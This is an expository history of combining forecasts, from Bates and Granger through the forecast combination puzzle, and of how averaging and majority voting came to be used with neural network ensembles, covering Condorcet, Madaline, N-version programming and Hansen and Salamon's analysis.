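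The Royal Statistical Society's journal printed the paper with a discussion, much of which attacked the whole approach. Statisticians at the time expected a forecaster to identify the process behind the data, model it, estimate the parameters and check the model before forecasting. Several discussants singled out the combinations that included a forecast from an ARIMA model, the family of models used in the Box-Jenkins method. They said that if adding another time-series forecast improved on the ARIMA forecast, then the ARIMA model was misspecified and the forecaster should fix it.

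This is logically sound when both forecasts use the same information. Charles Nelson had used the same reasoning as a test in 1972, when he regressed actual values on ARIMA forecasts and the forecasts of a large econometric model of the American economy. Both sets of forecasts got significant weights, so the econometric model had left out useful information available in the past values of the series.

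But a forecaster can learn that a model is wrong without learning which one is right. Combining makes sense for a forecaster who doubts that anyone can identify the true process and thinks that different models capture different parts of it. Hendry and Clements did find single methods that beat the combination for the output index, but they were working three decades later and already knew all the outcomes. The evidence at the time also gave little reason to expect more elaborate modelling to do better. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found in 1979 that simple methods generally forecast better than sophisticated ones, and in 28 of the 39 studies that J. Scott Armstrong reviewed in 1984, sophisticated methods were no better than simple ones.

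### The M-competition

Makridakis then organised a much bigger comparison, now called the M-competition, in which experts ran their own methods. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) compared 24 methods, including two combinations, on 1,001 series from firms, industries, national economies and population statistics. There were 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly series. The forecasters fitted each method to all but the last 18 monthly, 8 quarterly or 6 yearly values, then forecast those remaining values. Three methods, including Box-Jenkins, which took more than an hour per series, were run on only a sample of 111 series.

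Both combinations used the same six methods. Five were versions of exponential smoothing, and the sixth was an automatic method whose parameters adapted over time. "Combining A" was the simple average of their forecasts. "Combining B" weighted the forecasts with the matrix formula, using covariances that the team estimated separately for each series. Combining A performed very well overall and beat each of the six methods. Combining B also performed well, but not as well as A.

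This was a hard test for estimated weights. Each series required 21 variances and covariances, and the five smoothing methods were bound to make similar errors. On yearly data, Holt's method and the Holt-Winters method are identical, so the covariance matrix has no inverse unless one of them is left out. The weights were also based on how well each method fitted past data one step ahead, but were then used for forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Combining B's worse results are therefore good evidence against this way of estimating weights, but weaker evidence against weighting in general.

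A follow-up the next year supports this. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights, taken from Newbold and Granger. Two of the five were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the simple average. According to Clemen, the best procedures were again those that ignored the correlations, and their lead over the simple average was small. So past accuracy contained some useful information, but not much.

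### Granger and Ramanathan's regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramu Ramanathan took the subject in a different direction. They pointed out that the minimum-variance weights are the coefficients of a restricted regression. The forecaster regresses the actual values on the forecasts, leaves out the constant and forces the coefficients to add up to one. Granger and Ramanathan proposed dropping both restrictions and fitting

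actual = c + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + error

where F₁ and F₂ are the two forecasts, and c, w₁ and w₂ can take any value.

The constant c removes bias. Free weights can also correct forecasts that swing too much or too little. Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 4% in years when it turns out to be 3%, and 0% in years when it turns out to be 1%. Her errors average zero, so she is unbiased, but her forecasts swing twice as much as growth does. A constant of 1 and a weight of 0.5 would correct both forecasts exactly. If weights had to add up to one and she were the only forecaster, her weight would be one and her forecasts would stay uncorrected.

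The free regression always fits past data at least as well as the restricted one, because the restricted weights are among those it can choose. On new data it can do worse. As a rule of thumb, each number that a regression estimates from T past periods raises the expected squared error of its next forecast by a fraction of about 1/T. With two forecasts, the restricted regression estimates one number and the free one estimates three. If there are 30 past periods, the increase is about 3% for the restricted regression and about 10% for the free one, so the free regression has to correct a fairly serious fault in the forecasts to predict better.

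Granger and Ramanathan tried their method on forecasts of hog prices. David Bessler and Jon Brandt had already published one of the cleaner tests of weighting in 1981, using forecasts of cattle, hog and broiler chicken prices from an econometric model and an ARIMA model. Minimum-variance weights and weights that adapted over time both improved on the separate forecasts, but a simple average of the two forecasts did better still.

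Other researchers soon tested the free regression against the restricted one, and Clemen, who took part in the dispute, lists the results. T. C. Mills and M. J. Stephenson found in 1985 that restricting the weights slightly improved forecasts of the British money supply. Clemen found the same in his 1986 study of forecasts of gross national product (GNP), as did K. Holden and D. A. Peel that year with other economic forecasts. Holden and Peel added that the simple average also performed well. However, J. S. Holmen's 1987 simulation of company earnings forecasts slightly favoured the free regression.

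In 1988 Francis Diebold added a theoretical objection to weights that don't add up to one. If they add up to 0.9, a tenth of the actual value ends up in the combined error. Most economic series move slowly, so high values tend to follow high values. The combined errors will then come in runs even if the original forecasters' errors did not, and a forecaster could predict part of each error from the one before. Weights that add up to one avoid this. Holden and Peel compromised in 1989 by keeping the constant, which deals with bias, and making the weights add up to one.

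### GNP forecasts and Clemen's review

Clemen and Winkler (1986) compared ways of combining GNP forecasts from four major econometric models, with the simple average as the benchmark. Equal weights, a formula that ignored correlations, and a Bayesian method that shrinks the weights all performed well for both real and nominal GNP. Shrinking moves the estimated weights part of the way towards values that the forecaster thought reasonable beforehand. Diebold and Peter Pauly followed this up in 1987 within Granger and Ramanathan's regression, and got the largest improvement by shrinking the weights towards equality. Shrinking is a sensible middle course because past errors still influence the weights, but a few unusual ones cannot move them far.

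In his 1989 review of the field, Clemen wrote that the results were "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and that in many studies the simple average was the best method or nearly the best. He recommended that forecasting software include a routine for combining forecasts, even if it only averaged them. He also noted that the field had not explained why the simple average works so well or under what conditions other methods work better.

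The studies in his bibliography are less uniform than "virtually unanimous" suggests, and the exceptions help answer the second question. A. Bohara and colleagues showed in 1987 that a combination can do worse than a single forecast when that forecast is much more precise than the others. J. L. Ringuest and K. Tang found in the same year that averages of macroeconomic forecasts did relatively poorly because the forecasts tended to fall on the same side of the outcome. Stephen Figlewski's 1983 study of inflation forecasts most clearly favors estimated weights, which improved substantially on the simple average. His survey had too many respondents to estimate the full matrix, so he assumed a simple pattern for the correlations that left far fewer numbers to estimate.

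In 1976 Gordon Rausser and Ronald Oliveira had also found that, in forecasts of visits to wilderness areas, least-squares regression weights beat weights that ignored the covariances. Clemen suggested that their result might be the opposite of Newbold and Granger's because the sample sizes and correlations differed. Later theoretical work supports that guess.

### The forecast combination puzzle

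Economists now call the success of the simple average the "forecast combination puzzle". It is puzzling because the formula for estimating weights is supposed to find the best ones, and equal weights are among the options. But the proof that minimum-variance weights can't do worse than equal weights treats the weights as fixed numbers, while estimated weights change with every new forecast error.

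For two forecasts, the cost of a wrong weight is easy to calculate. If the weight on A misses the best value by an amount m, the combined error variance rises by m² times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights miss by the same amount every time. An estimated weight misses by a different amount in each sample, and if it is right on average, its mean squared miss is its own variance. Equal weights therefore win whenever

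(best weight − ½)² < variance of the estimated weight

When the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it will combine, this inequality follows from a formula in *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016).

Suppose forecast A has an error variance of 4, forecast B has one of 4.84, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is ordinary for economic forecasts. The covariance is then 3.52, and the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1.8. The best weight on A is 0.73, which gives a combined error variance of 3.87. The simple average puts a weight of 0.5 on A, 0.23 below the best weight, and has an error variance of 3.97. Knowing the best weights would therefore reduce the simple average's error variance by only 0.10, or 2.5%.

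When estimated from 20 past errors, the weight on A has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so estimates of 0.4 and 1.1 would both be unremarkable. The next table gives the expected error variance of each method when the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and independent across periods.

| Past errors | Minimum-variance weights, estimated | Weights from past accuracy, correlation ignored | Simple average |
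|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.36 | 3.95 | 3.97 |
| 20 | 4.09 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| 42 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 3.94 | 3.97 |

With 10 or 20 past errors, estimating the full formula is worse than using A alone, which has a variance of 4. It matches the simple average at 42 errors, more than ten years of quarterly forecasts. The rule that ignores the correlation produces estimates centred on the wrong weight, 0.55 instead of 0.73, but they stay fairly close to that value, and for short records the rule is the best of the three ways of combining the forecasts by about half a percent. Winkler and Makridakis found much the same ranking on real data, with a similarly small margin.

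Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis reached similar conclusions by simulation in 2009. They found that a simple average should be more accurate than estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal, and that forecasters who estimate weights should ignore the covariances. They also reexamined a published example of the puzzle that used forecasts of American output growth, and judged that the simple average's advantage had "no practical significance".

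Claeskens and colleagues built on one of Smith and Wallis's simulations. They generated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined two forecasts of the next value, one made from the latest value and the other from the value before it. They gave the forecasts their true parameters, so only the weights had to be estimated, using 30 observations. They repeated this a million times for each version of the series. Four versions are shown here, with the individual forecasts' variances calculated from the set-up.

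| Error variances of the two forecasts | Simple average | Correlation ignored | Full formula, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.56 and 1.39 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first row the best weights are exactly equal, so the full formula can only do worse than the simple average, here by about 3%. In the last row one forecast is more than twice as bad as the other, and the estimated weights reduce the error variance by 16%. Even there, the full formula is barely better than the better forecast alone, while the simple average is clearly worse. The simple average is therefore safe when the forecasts are of similar quality, as they usually are in practice, but not in general.

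### Why the best weights are usually nearly equal

Estimation error alone would not explain why plain averages did so well if the best weights brought large gains, so Elliott examined how large those gains could be. He used forecasts of American output growth since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the successor of the business outlook survey that began in 1968. The forecasters had fairly similar error variances, as one might expect, since poor forecasters tend to stop being asked. Their errors were also strongly correlated. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had a negative correlation, and few had a correlation below 0.4.

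Much of that correlation comes from events that nobody foresaw. A shock that hits every forecast adds the same amount to every entry in Σ. This leaves the best weights unchanged, but makes them harder to estimate and the gain from using them proportionally smaller. If the three forecasts with weights of 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11 also share a shock with a variance of 10, the best combination has a variance of 12.36 and the simple average 12.44, a difference of less than 1%. According to Elliott, estimating the weights increases the variance by a proportion of roughly (n − 1)/T, where n is the number of forecasts and T the number of past periods. With 30 periods, that adds about 0.8 to the variance here, ten times the reduction the best weights could achieve.

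He also ran the comparison directly on every group of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, 9,015 groups in all. He estimated the weights from the first two thirds of each record and tested them on the last third. On the first part, the estimated weights necessarily beat the simple average, often by a lot, because they were fitted to that data. On the last part, the simple average won in more than half of the groups. The groups share many members, so their results are far from independent, and some of the weights came from only ten quarters, but people who combine survey forecasts have to work under these conditions.

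### When the best weights change

In practice, the best weights change over time, though we have so far treated them as fixed values to be estimated. When the economy changes or a forecaster changes methods, weights that were right for the past become wrong for the future. This happened to the minimum-variance formula's weights for the output index in 1962.

The two forecasts with variances of 4 and 4.84 show how much this can raise the variance of the combined forecast. Suppose the forecaster knows the best weights perfectly, and then A and B swap variances, so that B is more accurate. The old weights now give a variance of 4.26, while the simple average stays at 3.97 because it treats the two forecasts alike. Compared with the simple average, the perfectly known weights lower the variance by 0.10 before the swap and raise it by 0.29 afterward, so they are worth using only if the chance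 of a reversal is below one in four. Most reversals would be milder or slower than this, but the weights would also be less than perfect.

Rules that favour recent errors adapt faster but give noisier weights, and researchers in the 1980s tried to avoid this trade-off with more elaborate models. Diebold and Pauly used weighted regressions to let the weights vary over time. Robert Engle, Granger and Dennis Kraft combined two inflation forecasts using a model in which the error variances change over time. Clemen reports that their changing weights did not improve on fixed ones.

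Simple methods have continued to do well in later tests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Véronique Genre and colleagues tried many ways of combining forecasts of growth and unemployment, and few beat the simple average. In the M4 competition, a successor to Makridakis's contest with results published in 2020, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. By then, some competing methods used machine learning to choose weights based on thousands of other series, so they relied less on the short record of any one series. Simple averages no longer win outright against such methods, but they remain the benchmark for new ones.

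### Averaging forecasts does not pool their information

The simple average can be hard to beat and still be far from the best possible forecast. Granger made this point in a 1989 article, and Wallis later worked out the algebra in more detail. Suppose that some information is public, that each forecaster also knows something the others don't, and that each makes the best use of what she has.

For example, public information points to economic growth of 2%. Forecaster A has private evidence that adds 1 point, and B has separate evidence that adds half a point. A forecasts 3% and B forecasts 2.5%, so their average is 2.75%. Someone who had all this information would forecast 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5%. The average gives the public information full weight, since both forecasts contain it, but gives each piece of private evidence only half weight. With ten forecasters, each piece would get a tenth.

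No fixed weights on A and B that add up to one can correct this. Granger solved the problem by adding a third forecast, made from the public information alone. With N forecasters, the full-information forecast is the sum of their individual forecasts minus N − 1 times the public forecast. In the example this is 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5. The public forecast gets a negative weight because every individual forecast includes the public information, so their sum counts it N times.

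Granger's example also answers part of the 1974 objection, in which the discussants assumed that combining helps only when a model is faulty. Neither forecaster in the example has made a mistake, and combining still helps because they know different things. The objection holds for two methods applied to the same past values, as in most of Newbold and Granger's tests, but not for a panel of forecasters with their own sources.

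Forecasters rarely publish what they would have said without their private information, but in 2010 Christopher Crowe found a way round this, using monthly forecasts of economic growth collected by the firm Consensus Economics. As Wallis describes the method, if the average relies too heavily on public information, its errors should be partly predictable from recent changes in the average. Crowe estimated that relationship for 38 countries over 1989 to 2006 and used it to adjust the average forecasts for 2007 and 2008. The adjustment reduced the root mean squared error by about 5% in some cases. Liu and Vasnev's correction to the airline forecasts is similar. Both methods keep the equal weights and then correct the average, which requires estimating only one or two numbers however many forecasts are averaged.

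## How did averaging and voting come to be used with neural networks?

In the late 1980s, neural network researchers often trained several networks on one task, because the result depended on a random start. They usually kept the best network and discarded the others, much as Bates and Granger's businessmen had discarded the second forecast. Combining the networks instead took little extra work. Voting already had a long history in jury theory, in the learning machines of the 1960s and in software engineering, where a large experiment had shown that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs.

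### Training several networks and keeping one

A feed-forward network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection weights, adds the products and applies an S-shaped function, often 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns the sum x into a number between 0 and 1. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text. Its input was a window of seven characters, coded as 203 numbers, and its 26 outputs described the sound of the middle character. With 80 hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and the output neurons, the network had more than 18,000 connection weights.

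Backpropagation finds these weights from examples. The network computes its output for a training input, and the algorithm measures the squared difference from the correct output. It then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the squared error. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

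new weight = old weight − μ × (change in squared error per unit change in the weight)

where μ sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this for many examples, usually going through the training set many times. Paul Werbos developed the method in 1971, but it became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rediscovered it and published it in 1986.

Training starts from small random weights because, if they were all zero, the hidden neurons would receive identical corrections and never learn different things. Each step makes a small change to reduce the error, so training can end at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error further. Starting from different weights may lead to a better minimum.

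Networks that fit the training examples equally well can also differ on new inputs. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, explain that many functions can agree with the same training set, so a network may learn one that is not quite the intended function. A network's generalization error is its error rate on inputs outside the training set. Researchers could estimate this error by cross-validation, testing each network on examples held back from training, and then choose the network with the lowest error.

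Keeping only the best network wastes information, as Sharkey and Sharkey point out, just as discarding a forecast does. A network that misclassifies 10% of inputs may correctly classify many of the inputs that a network with an 8% error rate gets wrong. The benefit depends on whether combining the networks can recover those correct answers when it isn't known which network is right.

### Condorcet's jurors and Widrow's Madaline

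The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose jurors choose between two verdicts, each juror is right with the same probability, and their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority verdict of a jury of three or more is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% with 101. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 jurors is right about 2% of the time.

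Condorcet's theorem involves no learning, since the jurors have a fixed accuracy and every vote counts equally. In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow and his students at Stanford built a machine that used a fixed rule to combine the outputs of units that learned. Each unit, called an Adaline, adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A Madaline, short for "many Adalines", feeds the outputs of several Adalines into a fixed logic device, which in one version takes a majority vote.

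Combining the units lets the machine solve problems that no single Adaline can, such as outputting +1 when two inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. Widrow and Lehr show a solution with two Adalines and a device that outputs +1 only if both Adalines do. Adding a third Adaline that always outputs −1 turns this rule into a majority vote.

| Inputs | Adalines that output +1 | Majority output | Adaline that is wrong |
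|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | first and second | +1 | third |
| +1 and then −1 | second only | −1 | second |
| −1 and then +1 | first only | −1 | first |
| both −1 | first and second | +1 | third |

The first two Adalines are each right on three of the four inputs and the third on only two, but the majority is always right because no two Adalines make a mistake on the same input. If voters with these accuracies made independent errors, their majority would be right only 75% of the time.

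The Madaline's training rule encourages this division of labour. It changes weights only when the majority is wrong, and then corrects only as many Adalines as it takes to reverse the vote, choosing those whose sums are closest to zero because they need the smallest changes. If three of five Adalines wrongly output −1, for example, it corrects only one of them. William Ridgway, who analysed the rule in his 1962 thesis, found that an Adaline corrected on a pattern was the most likely to be corrected when that pattern next appeared. He also found that showing the patterns in a fixed order could make the weights cycle, so the order had to be random. Even then, training could stop at a local minimum.

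Nils Nilsson's 1965 book *Learning Machines* used the name "committee machine" for the same arrangement, in which an odd number of threshold units with adjustable weights feed a fixed majority vote. In March of that year, Duda and Nilsson's *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* listed it among the classifiers they wanted to compare by computer simulation. They named Ridgway's method as a way to train it, and observed that people could usually give good informal arguments for such designs but seldom proofs.

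Sharkey and Sharkey trace the combining of networks back to Nilsson's book, which described the committee machine. That machine established the structure of combining several members by a fixed vote, but its members were single units that learned together, and each correction depended on how the others voted. In an ensemble, each network is trained separately on the whole task. Backpropagation could train the output layer as well as the hidden one, so the fixed vote was no longer necessary within a network. Ensembles brought back fixed votes and averages to combine complete networks.

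### Programs that vote

Software engineers tried voting among separately produced systems before neural network researchers did. In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs from the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that cost was a major obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one.

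If three programs fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some proponents therefore argued that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg.

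Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first large experiment designed to test whether the failures are independent. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. All 27 then ran on a million further random tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

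The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on slightly under 1%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, including two on which eight failed. The study's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests, so these programs clearly did not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson found that programmers had made similar mistakes. Studying at the same university did not explain the pattern, since one Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that a Virginia program failed. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on those 37 tests. About half of the faults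 involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, an idea that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had modeled mathematically in 1985.

Voting would nevertheless have helped. The published counts make it possible to calculate how an average group of three would have done:

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, average of 27 | 702 |
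| Three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Three programs, from the observed failures | about 37 |

The last row is an average over all 2,925 possible groups of three, where a group fails a test if at least two of its members do. Voting would have removed about 95% of the failures, but it would have removed nearly all of them if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Using one of the six programs that never failed would have been better than using the average group of three, but all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have picked out those six beforehand.

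Knight and Leveson stressed that their result covered one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not show that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli later argued that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still described correlated faults as a matter of debate.

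### Lincoln and Skrzypek's five networks

Producing several versions of a neural network takes much less work than writing several programs, because a researcher only has to repeat the training from different random weights. In *Synergy Of Clustering Multiple Back Propagation Networks* (1989), Lincoln and Skrzypek trained five networks this way and averaged their outputs. They called the ensemble a "cluster" and the unit that combined the outputs a "judge".

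The task was to identify which of eight spheres contained a point in three-dimensional space. The spheres had a radius of 1 and were centred on the corners of a cube, and neighbouring spheres touched. Each network had three inputs for the point's coordinates, one hidden layer and eight outputs, one per sphere. The correct output was 1 for the sphere containing the point and 0 for the others.

Lincoln and Skrzypek considered a simple average and a weighted one. For the weighted average, the judge measures how far each network's output is from the combined output. It then multiplies the network's weight by the ratio of the average deviation to that network's own deviation, and by a constant that controls the size of the adjustment. This shifts weight from outliers to networks whose outputs are close to the combined output.

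This rule differs from error-based weighting because it compares each network with the group, not with the correct answer. Suppose the correct output is 1, four networks output 0.1 and the fifth outputs 0.9. Their average is 0.26, so the fifth network deviates from it four times as much as each of the others. With the constant set to 1 and the weights rescaled to add up to one, the fifth network's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.06, and the combined output drops to 0.15. The rule can reduce the influence of one damaged network, but it makes the combined output less accurate when most networks share an error. Lincoln and Skrzypek did not report whether the rule did better than the simple average.

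Lincoln's patent *Clustered neural networks* covers the same experiments and gives numbers for results that the paper mostly plots. With 70 hidden neurons, none of the five networks learned all eight spheres. The best two learned six each, but the ensemble classified all eight correctly. For one sphere, only one network was right, so a majority vote would have failed. Averaging worked because the networks that failed to classify a point had outputs near 0 everywhere. They added almost nothing to the average, so the one network that recognized the sphere could determine the answer.

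With 15 hidden neurons, every network learned all eight spheres, and the results look different.

| Error | After 2,600 passes | After 7,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 0.0127 | 0.0040 |
| Worst network | 0.1555 | 0.0100 |
| Mean of the five networks' errors | 0.0450 | 0.0076 |
| Averaged output | 0.0450 | 0.0076 |

Averaging gave exactly the error of a typical network, which is what would happen if Lincoln measured error by the absolute size of the miss. The outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so every network is too low when the correct output is 1 and too high when it is 0. Because the networks all miss on the same side, their errors don't cancel. Averaging protected against picking the worst network, but keeping the best one would have given a much lower error.

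The paper's plots show larger advantages for the ensemble when the networks had partly learned a task, and none when they had learned it completely or not at all. There is less evidence on generalization. Lincoln and Skrzypek tested points outside the spheres, and the patent gives one result. For the point (0, 0, 1), which belongs to none of the eight categories, the ensemble's error was 1.445 and a single network's was 1.475, a difference of 2%.

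The ensemble also had five times as many hidden neurons as the single network it was compared with, and training it took about five times as much computation. Lincoln and Skrzypek addressed the difference in size by plotting one network's error against the size of its hidden layer, and found that adding neurons often did not help. This is a reasonable answer, but they made the plots after fixed amounts of training, and a larger network may need longer. They did not address the difference in computation, which seems to matter, judging from the patent's figures. Five networks trained for 2,600 passes each, or 13,000 in total, had an averaged error of 0.0450. Any one of the same networks, trained alone for 7,000 passes, had an error of about 0.0100 or less.

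Lincoln and Skrzypek also used the averaged output as a training target, so that each network could continue training once the correct answers were no longer available. If the averaged output is wrong, the networks can learn its mistakes and get steadily worse, which Lincoln and Skrzypek called "drift". In the patent's test, the networks had already learned the task well, and the ensemble's error fell from 0.0075 to 0.0048 over 30,000 passes without any correct answers. Networks that had never seen correct answers also came to agree with each other, but nobody could control what they agreed on.

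This kind of retraining was most useful when the networks were damaged. Lincoln and Skrzypek set the weight of a randomly chosen connection to zero after every 350 inputs to the ensemble, so each network lost a connection about every 1,750 inputs. The single network in the comparison was damaged at that rate.

| Passes since the first failure | Single network's error | Ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|
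| 0 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.019 |
| 20,000 | 1.161 | 0.044 |
| 30,000 | 1.553 | 0.067 |

By the end, the single network's error was 23 times the ensemble's. The damage rates were fair, but the ensemble had four other networks to offset each damaged one and a target for repairing it. A single network cannot repair itself this way, because its only target would be its own output, which leaves no error to correct. Running the damaged ensemble without retraining would have separated the two effects, but Lincoln and Skrzypek did not report such a test. They also assumed that the connections to the judge never failed, although a fault there could affect the whole ensemble's output.

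## Why did Hansen and Salamon expect a vote of networks to beat one network?

Lincoln and Skrzypek averaged five networks in 1989, but they had no theory of how much an ensemble should gain. Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark and Peter Salamon of San Diego State University offered one a year later, in "Neural Network Ensembles". Each network in their ensemble votes for the class it assigns to an input, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. Hansen and Salamon argued that separately trained networks make many of their mistakes on different inputs, so on a given input the networks that are right will usually outnumber those that are wrong.

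### Separate runs, different mistakes

Hansen and Salamon started from the fact that training has many local minima. The random starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches, and networks at different minima can classify some new inputs differently.

Symmetry accounts for some of the many minima. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of H hidden neurons has H! possible orders, so each minimum normally has H! copies. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe a further symmetry for neurons that use tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of such a neuron also leaves the output unchanged. Together the two symmetries give 2ᴴ × H! equivalent networks, or 3.7 billion for 10 hidden neurons.

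But a vote among these copies is no better than using one of them, because they all compute the same function and make the same mistakes. Symmetry explains why two runs can end with very different weights, but a vote can help only if training also reaches minima where the networks compute different functions.

Symmetry may contribute to that indirectly. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, showed that it creates saddle points, where the error is locally flat but some direction still leads downhill, and that these can keep training from reaching the best solution. In one experiment, they trained networks with five hidden neurons on data generated by a network with four. Only some of 50 random starts led to the best solution, whereas networks with 45 hidden neurons reached it consistently. The starting point can therefore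 matter a great deal for a network barely big enough for its task.

A more direct test is to compare the trained networks' predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and two harder collections. They counted how often two networks chose different classes for the same image. Reordered copies of a network never disagree, so this measure ignores them. Networks saved at different stages of one training run made similar predictions, but networks from different random starts disagreed much more. They also made variants of a finished network, for example by randomly switching off some of its neurons. At similar accuracy, these variants differed less from the original than a network trained from a new start did, and the gap widened on harder tasks.

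Whether the networks have to sit at separate minima is less clear. In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Lion, Noci and colleagues trained one network partway, then continued from that point five times with the examples in different orders. All five runs ended in the same basin, the region of low error around a minimum. Lion and colleagues averaged the five outputs and compared the accuracy with that of five networks trained from separate starts, using the same amount of training compute.

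| Image collection | Average single network | Five from one basin | Five from separate starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

The networks from one basin achieved most of the gain on the easiest collection and a little over half of it on the other two. Lion and colleagues closed much of the remaining gap by training networks in one basin to imitate the members of an ordinary ensemble. Starting networks separately is therefore a good way to get different mistakes, but the networks don't strictly need to reach different minima.

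Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that suitably reordering the hidden neurons of separately trained networks would place them all in one basin. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration worked only for very wide networks with one type of normalization, and later studies extended it to other types of normalization and, with a broader set of symmetries, to transformers. If the conjecture is true, it undermines the idea of many truly separate minima but not the vote, because reordering neurons doesn't change a network's predictions, so networks that disagreed before would still disagree.

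### The majority vote with independent errors

Suppose each of N networks misclassifies an input with probability p, and the errors are independent. There are C(N, k) ways to choose which k networks are wrong, and each has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. For an odd N, the majority is wrong when at least (N + 1)/2 networks are, so its error rate is

sum of C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for k from (N + 1)/2 to N

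With three networks, the vote's error rate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 0.2, exactly two networks are wrong with probability 0.096 and all three with probability 0.008, so the error rate is 0.104. With five networks, the probabilities of three, four and five wrong votes are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, and the error rate is 0.058. With seven networks, it falls to 0.033.

To see why the error keeps falling, add two networks to an odd number N. They can change the result only if the existing vote had a margin of one. If the wrong side led by one, two new correct votes rescue the ensemble. If the right side led by one, two new wrong votes spoil it. Subtracting the probability of a rescue from that of a spoiled vote gives the change in the error rate:

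C(N, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1), where m = (N + 1)/2

The first two factors can't be negative, so the sign depends only on 2p − 1. At p = 0.2, going from one network to three changes the error by 0.16 × (−0.6) = −0.096, and going from three to five changes it by another −0.046. If p is above one half, every added pair makes the vote worse. At p = 0.6, the error rises to 0.648 with three networks and 0.683 with five. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) starts from this identity, written for accuracy instead of error, to develop a general theory of repeated votes.

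An even number of networks can produce a tied vote, which the majority rule counts as an error because it requires more than half the votes. Four networks at p = 0.2 then have an error rate of 0.181, much worse than three. If a coin toss settles the ties, four networks do exactly as well as three, so adding the fourth still doesn't help.

This argument is Condorcet's jury theorem with networks as the jurors, and it became a standard way to teach ensembles. *How voting helps*, a 1998 lecture slide from the University of Washington, uses 21 classifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time. The chance that 11 or more of them are wrong is 2.6%, about a tenth of the error rate of a single classifier.

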